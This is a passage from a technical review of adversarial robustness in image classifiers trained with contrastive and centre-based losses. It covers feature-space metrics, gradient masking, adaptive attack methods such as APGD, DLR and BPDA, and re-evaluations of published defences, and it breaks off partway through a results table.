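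| Training | Distance from true class | Distance from wrong class | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.60 | not reported | 0% |
| Adversarial | 1.34 | 1.05 | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 2.31 | 1.04 | 45.98% |
| Adversarial with triplets | 1.19 | 1.09 | 50.03% |

Attacked images shift by far the most from their true class in the undefended network and the least in the triplet network. Among the defended networks, the ratio does not reliably predict robustness. Attacked images lie much farther from their true class with logit pairing than with plain adversarial training, yet logit pairing has slightly higher robust accuracy. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the triplet network has a larger ratio than plain adversarial training (1.07 against 1.04) but is about three percentage points more accurate under attack.

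The first ratio can also be high because the clean images of a class lie close together. It divides by their spread, so the same shift gives a larger ratio in a network with tighter classes. Mao and colleagues use a distance that cannot exceed 1, so an average ratio of 3.60 is possible only if the clean images of at least one class are, on average, less than 0.28 apart.

Adversarial training makes successful attacks rarer, but judging by the second ratio, those that succeed still place images roughly where an ordinary member of the wrong class would be. The ratio is 1.05, which means the mislabelled images are only 5% farther from the wrong class's clean images than those clean images are from one another. An image at the exact centre of a tight class would have a ratio of about 0.5.

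Mao and colleagues write that stronger attacks tend to move features closer to the wrong class, but their figures give this limited support. Raising the budget lowered the second ratio in only five of nine comparisons across three datasets, and for the triplet network on CIFAR-10 that ratio rose from 1.09 to 1.39.

### Relative distance and robust accuracy

Distance from the true class is an incomplete measure because adversarial training also brings different classes closer together. Bui and colleagues found that distances both within and between classes were much smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an undefended one. They therefore divide the average cosine distance within classes by the average distance between classes, including attacked images. They expect robust networks to have a low ratio.

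The table gives this relative distance for four ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. ADR is an earlier method by Bui and colleagues that also pulls each class's features closer together during adversarial training. Of the two contrastive networks, one compares each anchor image with the whole batch, and the other compares it only with images that share its predicted label.

| Training | Relative distance | PGD, 250 steps | AutoAttack |
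|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 48.1% | 36.1% |
| ADR | 0.63 | 51.5% | 38.6% |
| Contrastive, whole batch | 0.49 | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| Contrastive, same prediction | 0.48 | 53.7% | 42.0% |

Robust accuracy rises at every step as relative distance falls. Classes in the contrastive networks were more spread out than in the other two, but the distances between classes had grown even more, so ranking the networks by class tightness alone would have given the wrong order.

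The changes in relative distance and accuracy match less well in size than in order. Relative distance falls by 0.01 from adversarial training to ADR, while accuracy under PGD rises by 3.4 points. It falls by a further 0.14 from ADR to the first contrastive network, but accuracy rises by only 1.2 points. Bui and colleagues plot the same trend as training progresses and as the attack gets stronger, but they report no correlation coefficient.

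Part of the relation is automatic. Imagine a network that places each of ten classes at a single point, with all the points equally far apart. Suppose an attack moves a share p of the images to the points of other classes, spread evenly among them. If the distance between two points is 1, attacked images are on average p away from clean images of their own class and 1 − p/9 away from those of other classes. The ratio between the two is

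$$\frac{p}{1 - p/9}$$

Raising robust accuracy from 48.1% to 53.7% lowers this ratio from 0.55 to 0.49, although the clean clusters are perfect in both cases. In this example, relative distance is the attack's success rate on another scale. Real classes are not points, so the measured ratio also contains other information, but it would still correlate to some extent with robust accuracy, whatever caused the robustness.

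The contrastive loss may not be what made the last two networks more robust, because Bui and colleagues also trained both with their prediction penalty. In their ablations, a network with the penalty alone did about as well under PGD as the first contrastive network, and one with the contrastive term alone did worse than plain adversarial training. They do not report relative distances for these two ablation networks, which would test the proposed relation much better. If the contrastive-only network has a low relative distance despite its low robust accuracy, the relation fails.

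### Similarity between clean and attacked layers

Ghofrani and colleagues used CKA to compare clean and attacked features throughout ResNet-50 networks trained with cross-entropy, SupCon or a label-free contrastive loss. Under all three losses, clean and attacked features differed strongly after standard training, especially near the end of the network, and were much more similar after adversarial training. The paper presents these results as heat maps and curves without numbers, so small differences between the losses are hard to judge.

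Adversarial training also made networks trained with different losses more alike. In the upper layers, their features for adversarial examples had much more in common than those of standard networks, which had little in common. Ghofrani and colleagues describe this as convergence towards a universal set of features, which is a broad claim because the networks shared an architecture. Such convergence would help explain why a contrastive term often adds little to a strong adversarial training baseline.

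The exception to this pattern was a network that combined label-free adversarial pretraining with a standard linear layer. Its clean and attacked features became less similar in the middle layers, and its robust accuracy was low. Full adversarial fine-tuning reduced this drop in similarity and improved robustness. Ghofrani and colleagues also connect the improvement with greater similarity between distant layers, but an earlier version of their paper linked it to greater differences between layers, which suggests that the heat maps can be interpreted in opposite ways.

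In a further experiment, they varied the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. Larger budgets made clean and attacked features more similar, particularly in the last layers. They conclude that increasing this similarity improves robustness, but changing the training attack could have raised similarity and robustness separately. Isolating the effect of similarity would require changing it while holding the training attack fixed.

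### Clean clusters as a guide to robustness

Ghofrani and colleagues also inferred robustness from t-SNE plots of standard-trained networks. Adding labels to the label-free loss gave clearer class boundaries, which they suggest makes images harder to perturb successfully. Plots by Bui and colleagues show that this inference is unsafe. Their undefended ResNet-20 separated the clean classes well, but attacked images lay in regions where the network was confident of the wrong label. Adversarial training made the network more robust even though it made the clean classes less distinct.

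Park and colleagues' distances let readers compare networks without plots. For each ResNet-18, the table gives the distance between the closest pair of test and training images from different classes, both for clean and for attacked test images. It also gives the distance between the farthest pair of clean test and training images from the same class. The last column gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

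| Training | Closest, different classes, clean | Closest, different classes, attacked | Farthest, same class, clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.36 | 0.94 | 23.5 | 0% |
| SupCon | 3.55 | 1.45 | 19.8 | 0.02% |
| Adversarial | 0.97 | 1.48 | 22.7 | 38.15% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 1.52 | 1.46 | 22.7 | 40.03% |
| AdvCL | 2.09 | 1.76 | 20.0 | 41.08% |
| AFA | 3.67 | 3.26 | 18.1 | 52.05% |

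SupCon separates clean classes almost as widely as AFA and far more widely than plain adversarial training, but it has practically no robust accuracy at 8/255. Plain adversarial training has the smallest separation of all, yet its robust accuracy is 38.15%. Bui and colleagues' own SupCon network is further evidence that clustering clean images by class does not ensure robustness. It classified 93.80% of clean test images correctly, but only 1.2% under 5-step PGD and none under 250-step PGD.

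Under attack, the closest classes are 3.26 apart in AFA's feature space and 1.45 apart in SupCon's. SupCon's distance is almost the same as that of TRADES and plain adversarial training, although those two networks keep about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack.

These distances follow robust accuracy far less closely than nearest-neighbour accuracy does, partly because each distance comes from a single extreme pair of images, while nearest-neighbour accuracy uses every test image. With plain adversarial training, for example, the smallest distance between classes rises from 0.97 to 1.48 under attack. It would make little sense for an attack to move the classes as a whole further apart, but one unusual clean image can produce this result.

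Nearest-neighbour accuracy on attacked features is a weak explanation of robustness because the network labels an image from its features. If those features stay among images of the right class, the label will usually stay right too, so explaining robustness by stable features is almost circular. The measurement is still useful for finding the layers where an attack takes effect and for checking whether a training method has changed the features it was meant to change.

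A weak attack can also make features seem more stable than they are. Park and colleagues measured attacked features only with 20-step PGD, which missed adversarial examples for almost 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images on their SupCon network. The features of those images could seem stable only because the attack failed. Their adversarially trained network shows an 11-point gap between PGD and a stronger attack, so its nearest-neighbour accuracy of 47.82% on attacked images probably overstates how stable its features are.

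## How to attack a classifier trained with a contrastive loss

PGD missed many adversarial examples on Park and colleagues' SupCon network, and running it for more steps might not have helped. A gradient attack fails when the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction. Several ordinary properties of contrastively trained classifiers can cause this without making the classifier more robust.

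### Large logit gaps

Croce and Hein trace one common failure to the formula for the cross-entropy gradient:

$$\nabla_x CE = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. A step along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, each in proportion to its weight. With two classes, both weights equal the probability of the wrong class, which is $1/(1 + e^g)$, where $g$ is the correct logit minus the wrong one. The weight is 0.119 when $g = 2$ and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when $g = 40$.

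PGD within an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small weight on a logit does no harm unless it rounds to zero. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1. At a gap of 40 between the logits, the weight on the correct logit is therefore exactly zero, and PGD steps only in the direction that raises the wrong logit. Beyond a gap of about 100, the probability of the wrong class also rounds to zero, and the image stays unchanged however many steps the attack takes.

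Multiplying all the logits by 20 widens a gap of 2 between two logits to 40 but doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. The logits of Atzmon and colleagues' network were too large for the cross-entropy gradient to be useful to an attacker. Switching AutoAttack's version of PGD to a loss that ignores the scale of the logits lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 79.67% to 41.16%.

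Contrastive training can lead to large gaps between logits in two ways. In the usual two-stage recipe, a linear layer is trained on the frozen features with cross-entropy. If the classes are well separated, the layer can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its weights, which widens the gaps. Other classifiers have no linear layer and instead divide the cosine similarity to each class centre by a temperature τ. For an image at its own corner of a ten-class simplex, the similarity is 1 to the right centre and −1/9 to the others, so the gap is 1.11/τ. At τ = 0.1 the gap is 11, which is small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to give a usable gradient. At τ = 0.01 it is 111, and the gradient rounds to zero. The temperature in the SupCon loss does not directly affect the gaps of a classifier with a separate linear layer.

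### Normalised features and hard decisions

Scaling a feature vector to length 1 divides the gradient by the vector's original length, so the gradient passed back through a vector of length 50 is a fiftieth of what it would be for a vector of length 1. This doesn't affect PGD's sign step unless rounding changes the gradient's signs, but an attack whose steps are proportional to the raw gradient may barely change the image.

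Normalisation also removes the part of the gradient that lies along the feature vector. If an image's feature points exactly at its class centre, a tiny turn in any direction leaves the similarity almost unchanged, so the gradient of the correct logit is zero. With two classes at opposite points of the sphere, the gradient of the wrong logit is zero as well. A larger turn would still lower the correct logit, so the zero gradient does not make the image robust. Starting PGD from a random point within the perturbation budget usually moves the feature away from this point.

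The final step of the classifier can remove or weaken the gradient that an attack relies on. If a classifier returns only the label of the nearest class centre, its output is constant except where the label changes, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. A vote among nearest neighbours has the same problem. Another classifier might move the feature 90% of the way towards the nearest centre before applying a linear layer, which shrinks the gradient to a tenth of its normal size. That gradient also doesn't capture how the output would change if a different centre became the nearest, which is what the attacker wants to happen.

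In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Gradients can be missing or wrong because of hard decisions or rounding, vary because the defence uses randomness at test time, or vanish or explode in very deep computations. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal guarantee, and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

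### Losses and searches that still work

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss in AutoAttack removes the dependence on scale. With $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ for the sorted logits, it is

$$DLR(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Scaling every logit by the same factor, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change this ratio. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. It needs at least three classes.

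The C&W loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, also avoids the vanishing softmax weights, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein compared the losses on networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Search | Cross-entropy | C&W loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
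| APGD, adaptive step size | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to six points, and adapting the step size lowered it by another one or two. The C&W and DLR losses had similar averages, but on individual networks the C&W loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss. This lets it explore the permitted region with long steps before refining the result with shorter ones. On most of the networks where APGD did worse than ordinary PGD, the defence masked its gradients and a fixed step of twice the budget worked best. An attacker who suspects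 masking should therefore also try very large fixed steps.

A targeted attack chooses a wrong class $t$ in advance and tries to raise its logit above the correct one:

$$DLR_t(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

The attacker repeats the targeted attack for several classes. An untargeted attack usually moves towards whichever wrong class leads early on, but another class may have a closer boundary. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found targeted DLR stronger than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons, by as much as 12.5 points, even though the untargeted version had five random restarts.

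The choice of target class should matter particularly for a SupCon classifier, because if its classes are evenly spaced, the wrong-class logits of a clean image are nearly equal and their order is a poor guide to the easiest target. AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100, where an attacker with enough computing time should try more.

When gradients are useless, a random search such as Square Attack can still find adversarial examples because it needs only the classifier's scores. It is a poor replacement for gradient attacks in other cases. On the network where Square Attack did worst, accuracy was 70 percentage points higher than under the best attack. The corresponding worst-case gap was 89 points for APGD with the cross-entropy loss and less than 12 for APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

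### An adaptive attack in order

The attack should begin with the classifier as deployed, from the original pixels to the final label. This includes any image rescaling, the encoder, any feature normalisation and the final layer, but not the projection head if the developers discarded it after training. Some networks, such as those trained with ACL, have separate batch-normalisation settings for clean and attacked images, and the attacker must use the deployed network's settings.

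Attacking the contrastive loss instead of the label can make a network look far more robust than it is, as happened with Ghofrani and colleagues' label-free network. The main attack should therefore use losses computed on the classifier's logits, both cross-entropy and targeted DLR, with random restarts and several step sizes.

Next, the attacker deals with steps in the classifier that have no useful gradient. In Athalye and colleagues' method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attack runs the real classifier forwards and replaces these steps with a smooth substitute only when it computes the gradient. The substitute's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the substitute in both directions is simpler but much less reliable. It did not work at all against one of the ICLR defences and was many times less effective against another.

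An attacker can easily replace a nearest-centre rule with the equivalent linear layer, which has ordinary gradients. If the classifier uses a vote among neighbours, the attacker can replace the vote with a sum of each class's similarities to the image, giving closer neighbours more weight. If the classifier randomly alters the image or its features at test time, each gradient reflects only one random draw, so averaging gradients over many draws gives a better direction. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step.

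The attacker can then add an attack on the features themselves. For a wrong class $t$ whose clean features average $\mu_t$, it searches for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|g(x + \delta) - \mu_t\|^2$$

If the deployed classifier normalises its features, the attack should too. The gradient at the feature vector grows with the vector's distance from $\mu_t$, whereas the cross-entropy weights shrink as the correct class's lead grows, so this attack has a strong signal when cross-entropy has none. Its result works best as a starting point for the targeted DLR attack, because a feature vector can move most of the way towards $\mu_t$ and still be classified correctly. The attack cannot help if the encoder is flat around the image, since every gradient passes through the encoder. A random search, or adversarial examples transferred from another network, may still succeed there.

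Finally, the evaluator counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 31 to 80, each leaves 50% robust accuracy, but only 20 images survive both. Reporting the result of the strongest single attack would therefore give 50% instead of 20%. On one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, the best single attack left 29.10% robust accuracy and all four together left 26.93%.

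Withstanding even a careful adaptive attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does.

### Warning signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack fools more images than an iterative one, probably because the iterative attack has got stuck.
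- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random sampling within the budget, with perhaps 100,000 tries per image, succeeds where the gradient attack failed.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the attack's success rate.

The test with a very large budget is easy to run and has a clear pass mark. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, which is wrong for 90% of a balanced ten-class test set. If an attack at that budget leaves more than 10% accuracy, it has missed adversarial examples that must exist. A competent attack should reduce accuracy to zero, since it can also choose among many images other than grey.

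Carlini and colleagues published broader guidelines for evaluating defences in 2019. According to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, Carlini's group warned that testing at one budget can make a failed attack look like robustness, and recommended using several budgets and attacks adapted to the defence. Croce and Hein found that researchers could overestimate robustness even when they tried to follow the guidelines.

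Researchers have also treated the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence's gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the test is not conclusive because the signs do not cover every case of obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues gave a similar caution in the original list. Established training methods need checking too. Talluri cites 2025 work in which TRADES, a common baseline for contrastive defences, masked gradients at some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights.

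### Imbalanced gradients

A defence can misdirect an attack even when all its gradients exist and none has vanished. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the C&W loss, which has one term for the largest wrong logit and one for the correct logit. If the two terms pull the image in opposite directions, the attack follows the steeper one, which may lead it in a poor direction.

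In a one-dimensional example, the image is at 0 and the attacker can move it anywhere between −2 and 2. The correct class's logit falls steeply at first to the right, and the wrong class's logit rises gently to the left. The attack therefore moves right and ends at 2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at −2.

Ma and colleagues found the same effect in four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. PGD fooled more images when it only raised the largest wrong logit than when it used the full C&W loss. For one image, the attack succeeded in a direction that also raised the correct logit, because the wrong logit rose faster.

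The margin-decomposition attack by Ma and colleagues uses only one of the loss's two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, switching terms at each restart, and the full loss for the remaining 80. They also built an ensemble that keeps AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack and FAB but replaces its other two attacks with versions of their own. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for some of the 17 defences they tested. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are variants of adversarial training.

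| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack | Margin-decomposition ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial with hypersphere embedding | 52.87% | 51.85% | 51.09% | 51.06% |
| MMA | 47.96% | 43.82% | 41.51% | 41.34% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% | 36.25% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% | 36.55% |

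PGD overstated the robustness of the last two networks by more than 30 points, but AutoAttack had already revealed almost all of that overstatement. The new ensemble was stronger than AutoAttack on 13 of the 17 defences, by at most 0.40 points, and slightly weaker on two. Talluri credits this attack to Guo and colleagues and gives a different count. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a serious objection to results that rest on PGD alone, but a minor one to results measured with AutoAttack. The ensemble leaves out Square Attack, so it could do worse than AutoAttack against a classifier with no usable gradients.

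The likely causes of false robustness are relevant to contrastive losses. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both use label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability and divide the rest equally among the other classes. Ma and colleagues tested its effect by training networks with and without it. Without label smoothing, a network trained without adversarial examples had 0% accuracy under PGD. With label smoothing, accuracy was 48.09% under FGSM and 10.86% under PGD, but still 0% under margin decomposition. PGD was much stronger than FGSM on this network, so the first warning sign was absent even though all of the apparent robustness was false.

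Ma and colleagues suggest that MMA training has a similar effect because it moves the nearest boundary away until the boundaries with all other classes are about equally distant. At the minimum of the SupCon loss, the classes form a simplex, so every wrong class is likewise equally similar to the image. This could explain why PGD did so badly against Park and colleagues' SupCon network, although Park and colleagues did not test this. The angular margin of hypersphere embedding apparently causes little imbalance, since the margin decomposition attack lowered its accuracy by only about a point.

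Equal wrong logits also weaken the untargeted DLR loss. If the correct logit is 4 and the wrong ones are 2 and 1, a small rise in the runner-up increases the loss three times as much as an equal fall in the correct logit. If all the wrong logits are equal, lowering the correct one has no first-order effect on the loss, so the attack first has to raise one wrong logit above the rest.

### Whole robustness curves

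AutoAttack measures accuracy at a single budget ε. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. The robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε, so one set of distances gives the accuracy at every budget. For example, if three images need changes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the robust accuracy is two thirds at ε = 0.015, one third at 8/255 (about 0.031), and zero at 0.06.

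The method runs several such attacks on each image and keeps the smallest change that any of them finds. A selection procedure divides a fixed number of forward and backward passes among the attacks, giving more to whichever improves the result most per pass. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for each network.

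At AutoAttack's own budgets, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks for L2 changes, and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. For L-infinity changes, which most papers on contrastive defences use, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 networks and was 0.2 points weaker on average. AutoAttack is therefore still the better choice for reporting a single robust accuracy figure at 8/255.

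The curves show that the ranking of defences changed with the budget, which an attack at a single budget cannot show. Under L2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking over the range tested. A curve would also suit contrastive networks without adversarial training, since AutoAttack distinguishes between them only at budgets well below 8/255.

All the attacks in the pool are white-box and use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks do not faithfully test defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. A classifier with a hard nearest-centre step could therefore look more robust than it is along the whole curve. They note that the pool could also include black-box attacks, because the method needs only the distance that each attack finds.

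## Published defences attacked again

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests included several networks whose training rearranges the features. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took the slower approach of designing a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but it was often one designed for an earlier defence.

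### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blame adversarial examples on classes that lie too close together in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss gives each of the K classes a trainable centre $c_k$ and adds this term to cross-entropy:

$$L_{PC} = \|g(x) - c_y\| - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne y} \left( \|g(x) - c_j\| + \|c_y - c_j\| \right)$$

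The first part of the loss pulls an image's features towards the centre of its class, and the rest pushes both the features and that centre away from all the other centres. Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet, after 200 epochs of ordinary training.

Mustafa and colleagues' loss has no minimum. If every feature vector sits exactly on its own centre, the loss equals minus twice the average distance to the other centres, so training can keep lowering it by scaling up all the vectors and centres, which adds no protection. They state that robustness is guaranteed when the gap between classes exceeds twice the farthest distance an attack can move a feature vector. Their loss widens the gap but does not limit that distance.

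On CIFAR-10, they reported 27.2% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.03, just below 8/255, without adversarial training. The same network trained with cross-entropy had 0.01% accuracy. Adding adversarial training to their defence raised its accuracy to 46.7%. Their PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.03 from its starting point, half the width of the permitted range.

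They also checked for gradient masking and found none of the signs they looked for. PGD fooled more images than FGSM, white-box attacks did better than black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. An adaptive attack on the combined loss lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%.

Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on a network with 89.16% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 32.32%. These figures match none of the CIFAR-10 networks in Mustafa and colleagues' main results, so it is unclear whether this network was adversarially trained. APGD used the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary PGD and reduced accuracy to 8.16%, so a longer and better-tuned search was enough to remove three quarters of the reported robustness. Targeted FAB alone reduced accuracy to 0.71%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 0.28%, or 28 of the 10,000 test images.

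Popovic and colleagues warned about cases like this, in which a defence passes the checks for masked gradients but has almost no robustness.

### Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed another loss built on class centres in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, a year before Pang's work on hypersphere embedding. Earlier work had found that robust classifiers need many more training images than ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 may have too few, so they try to make better use of the available images by packing each class's features densely together. Cross-entropy does not do this, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and features can keep moving outwards as the loss falls.

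The Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss acts on the features directly:

$$L_{MMC} = \frac{1}{2}\, \|g(x) - \mu_y\|^2$$

Pang and colleagues fix the centres $\mu_k$ as far apart as possible before training. For centres of equal length, this arrangement is the regular simplex found at the minimum of the SupCon loss. The classifier returns the class with the nearest centre. Since the loss needs no pairs or triplets, it adds little computation to ordinary training.

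On CIFAR-10, a network with 93.52% clean accuracy and no adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% at 8/255. Pang and colleagues write that they tested the loss with strong adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues write that the paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks. The original attacks missed nearly every adversarial example that the later ones found.

Tramèr and colleagues first examined the logits, which this classifier computes from the distances to the centres. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant improved the attack only a little, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%.

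The attackers then replaced cross-entropy with a loss that moved an image's features towards the centre of each wrong class in turn. This matches how the classifier works, since it assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

AutoAttack broke the same defence without being adapted to it. In Croce and Hein's test, APGD on cross-entropy hardly worked, leaving accuracy at 89.48%. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 35.82%, while targeted APGD with the DLR loss and targeted FAB each reduced it to 0.00%.

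Another of the thirteen defences, by Verma and Swami, had fixed targets. They assigned each class a string of zeros and ones, trained several networks to output the digits, and chose the class whose string was closest to their output. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where a working attack should leave at most 10%. They took the results as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy dropped quickly at first as the budget grew.

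Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary operations and switching to the C&W loss lowered accuracy to below 20%. Targeting all nine wrong classes, with five restarts each, lowered it to below 5%.

### Triplet and max-margin losses with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy when attacked again. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for four of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alongside the accuracy originally reported. The last row shows the results for Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarial training.

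| Training | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 43.48% |
| Triplet | 86.21% | 50.03% | 49.65% | 47.44% | 47.41% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | 50.12% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Adversarial | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

MMC with adversarial training had the highest reported accuracy of the four, but it fell 11.5 points to 43.48% when attacked again. This was slightly below plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was six points lower. Its network was also much smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. Adversarial training very probably accounts for most of the remaining accuracy, because MMC without it had none left under attack. Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack still overstated robustness by more than 13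 points, which suggests that adversarial training had not removed the masking.

The triplet network of Mao and colleagues lost 2.6 points, and the plain network with the same architecture lost 3.0. Other ordinary forms of adversarial training in the same test lost about three to five points. No gradient attack failed badly on the triplet network. Of the feature-based losses that Croce and Hein re-tested on CIFAR-10 at this budget, the evidence for a real gain is strongest for the triplet term, though it comes from only one network of each kind.

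MMA training, which is designed to increase each image's distance to the decision boundary, at first appeared to match plain adversarial training but ended 2.6 points below it. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left the MMA network with 50.26% accuracy even with five restarts, while the targeted version left it with 41.74%. The same switch lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points on the triplet network and 1.8 on the plain one. This fits the suggestion by Ma and colleagues that MMA makes all the boundaries about equally distant. The MMA network was also smaller than the plain one, which may explain some of the gap between them.

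MMA lost less accuracy in two other tests. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell from 92.59% to 91.40%, while that of plain adversarial training fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5, the accuracy of a separate MMA network fell from 66.18% to 66.09%. The original CIFAR-10 evaluation was therefore reliable for L2 attacks but overstated accuracy under L-infinity attacks by nearly six points.

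### ANCRA

*Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ANCRA, which adds asymmetric negative contrast and reverse attention to adversarial training. The aim is to keep the features of different classes far apart and those of an image and its attacked copy close together.

The negative contrast compares an image x with an image $x^o$ of another class, which the training program has attacked so that the network mistakes it for x's class. If the network predicts the same class h for both, the loss gains the term

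$$L_{ANC} = \sqrt{\hat{p}_h(x)\; p_h(x^o)}$$

Here $p_h$ is the predicted probability of class h, and the hat means training treats that value as fixed. Suppose x is an image of a cat with a cat probability of 0.9, and $x^o$ is an attacked image of a dog with a cat probability of 0.4. The term is 0.6, and training can lower it only by reducing the dog image's cat probability. Fixing the cat image's probability keeps the term from pushing that image out of its own class.

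Reverse attention changes the classifier itself. At test time, the network computes ordinary scores and picks a class h. It then multiplies each feature by the linear layer's weight for that feature and class h, and applies the linear layer again. In its simplest form, without offsets, the final score for class k is

$$z'_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\, w_{h,i}\, g_i(x)$$

During training, the true class takes the place of h.

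In the second set of scores, the score for class h is a sum of features, each multiplied by a squared weight. A standard ResNet's features are never negative, so no term in this sum is negative, and h will usually have the highest score in the second set as well as the first. The first set therefore largely decides the label, but an ordinary attack follows the gradient of the second set and treats h as fixed, because choosing h is a discrete step with no gradient.

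An example with two features shows how this can mislead the attack. Class A has weights 2 and −1, and class B has weights −1 and 2. An image with features 1 and 0.8 has first scores of 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so h is A. After the weighting, the final scores are 4.8 for A and −3.6 for B.

The real boundary lies where the two features are equal. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can change the label to B by lowering the first to 0.8 and raising the second to 1. But with h fixed at A, A's final lead is six times the first feature plus three times the second, so the attack lowers both, to 0.8 and 0.6. The image is still labelled A, and A's lead in the first scores is unchanged. The weighting also widens the original gap from 0.6 to 8.4, which shrinks the cross-entropy weights on the gradient from 0.35 to 0.0002.

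The table gives the reported CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at 8/255. Zhou and colleagues' adaptive PGD maximises the whole training loss, including the loss on the scores computed before the weighting.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.90% | 58.41% | 44.35% | 42.14% | – |
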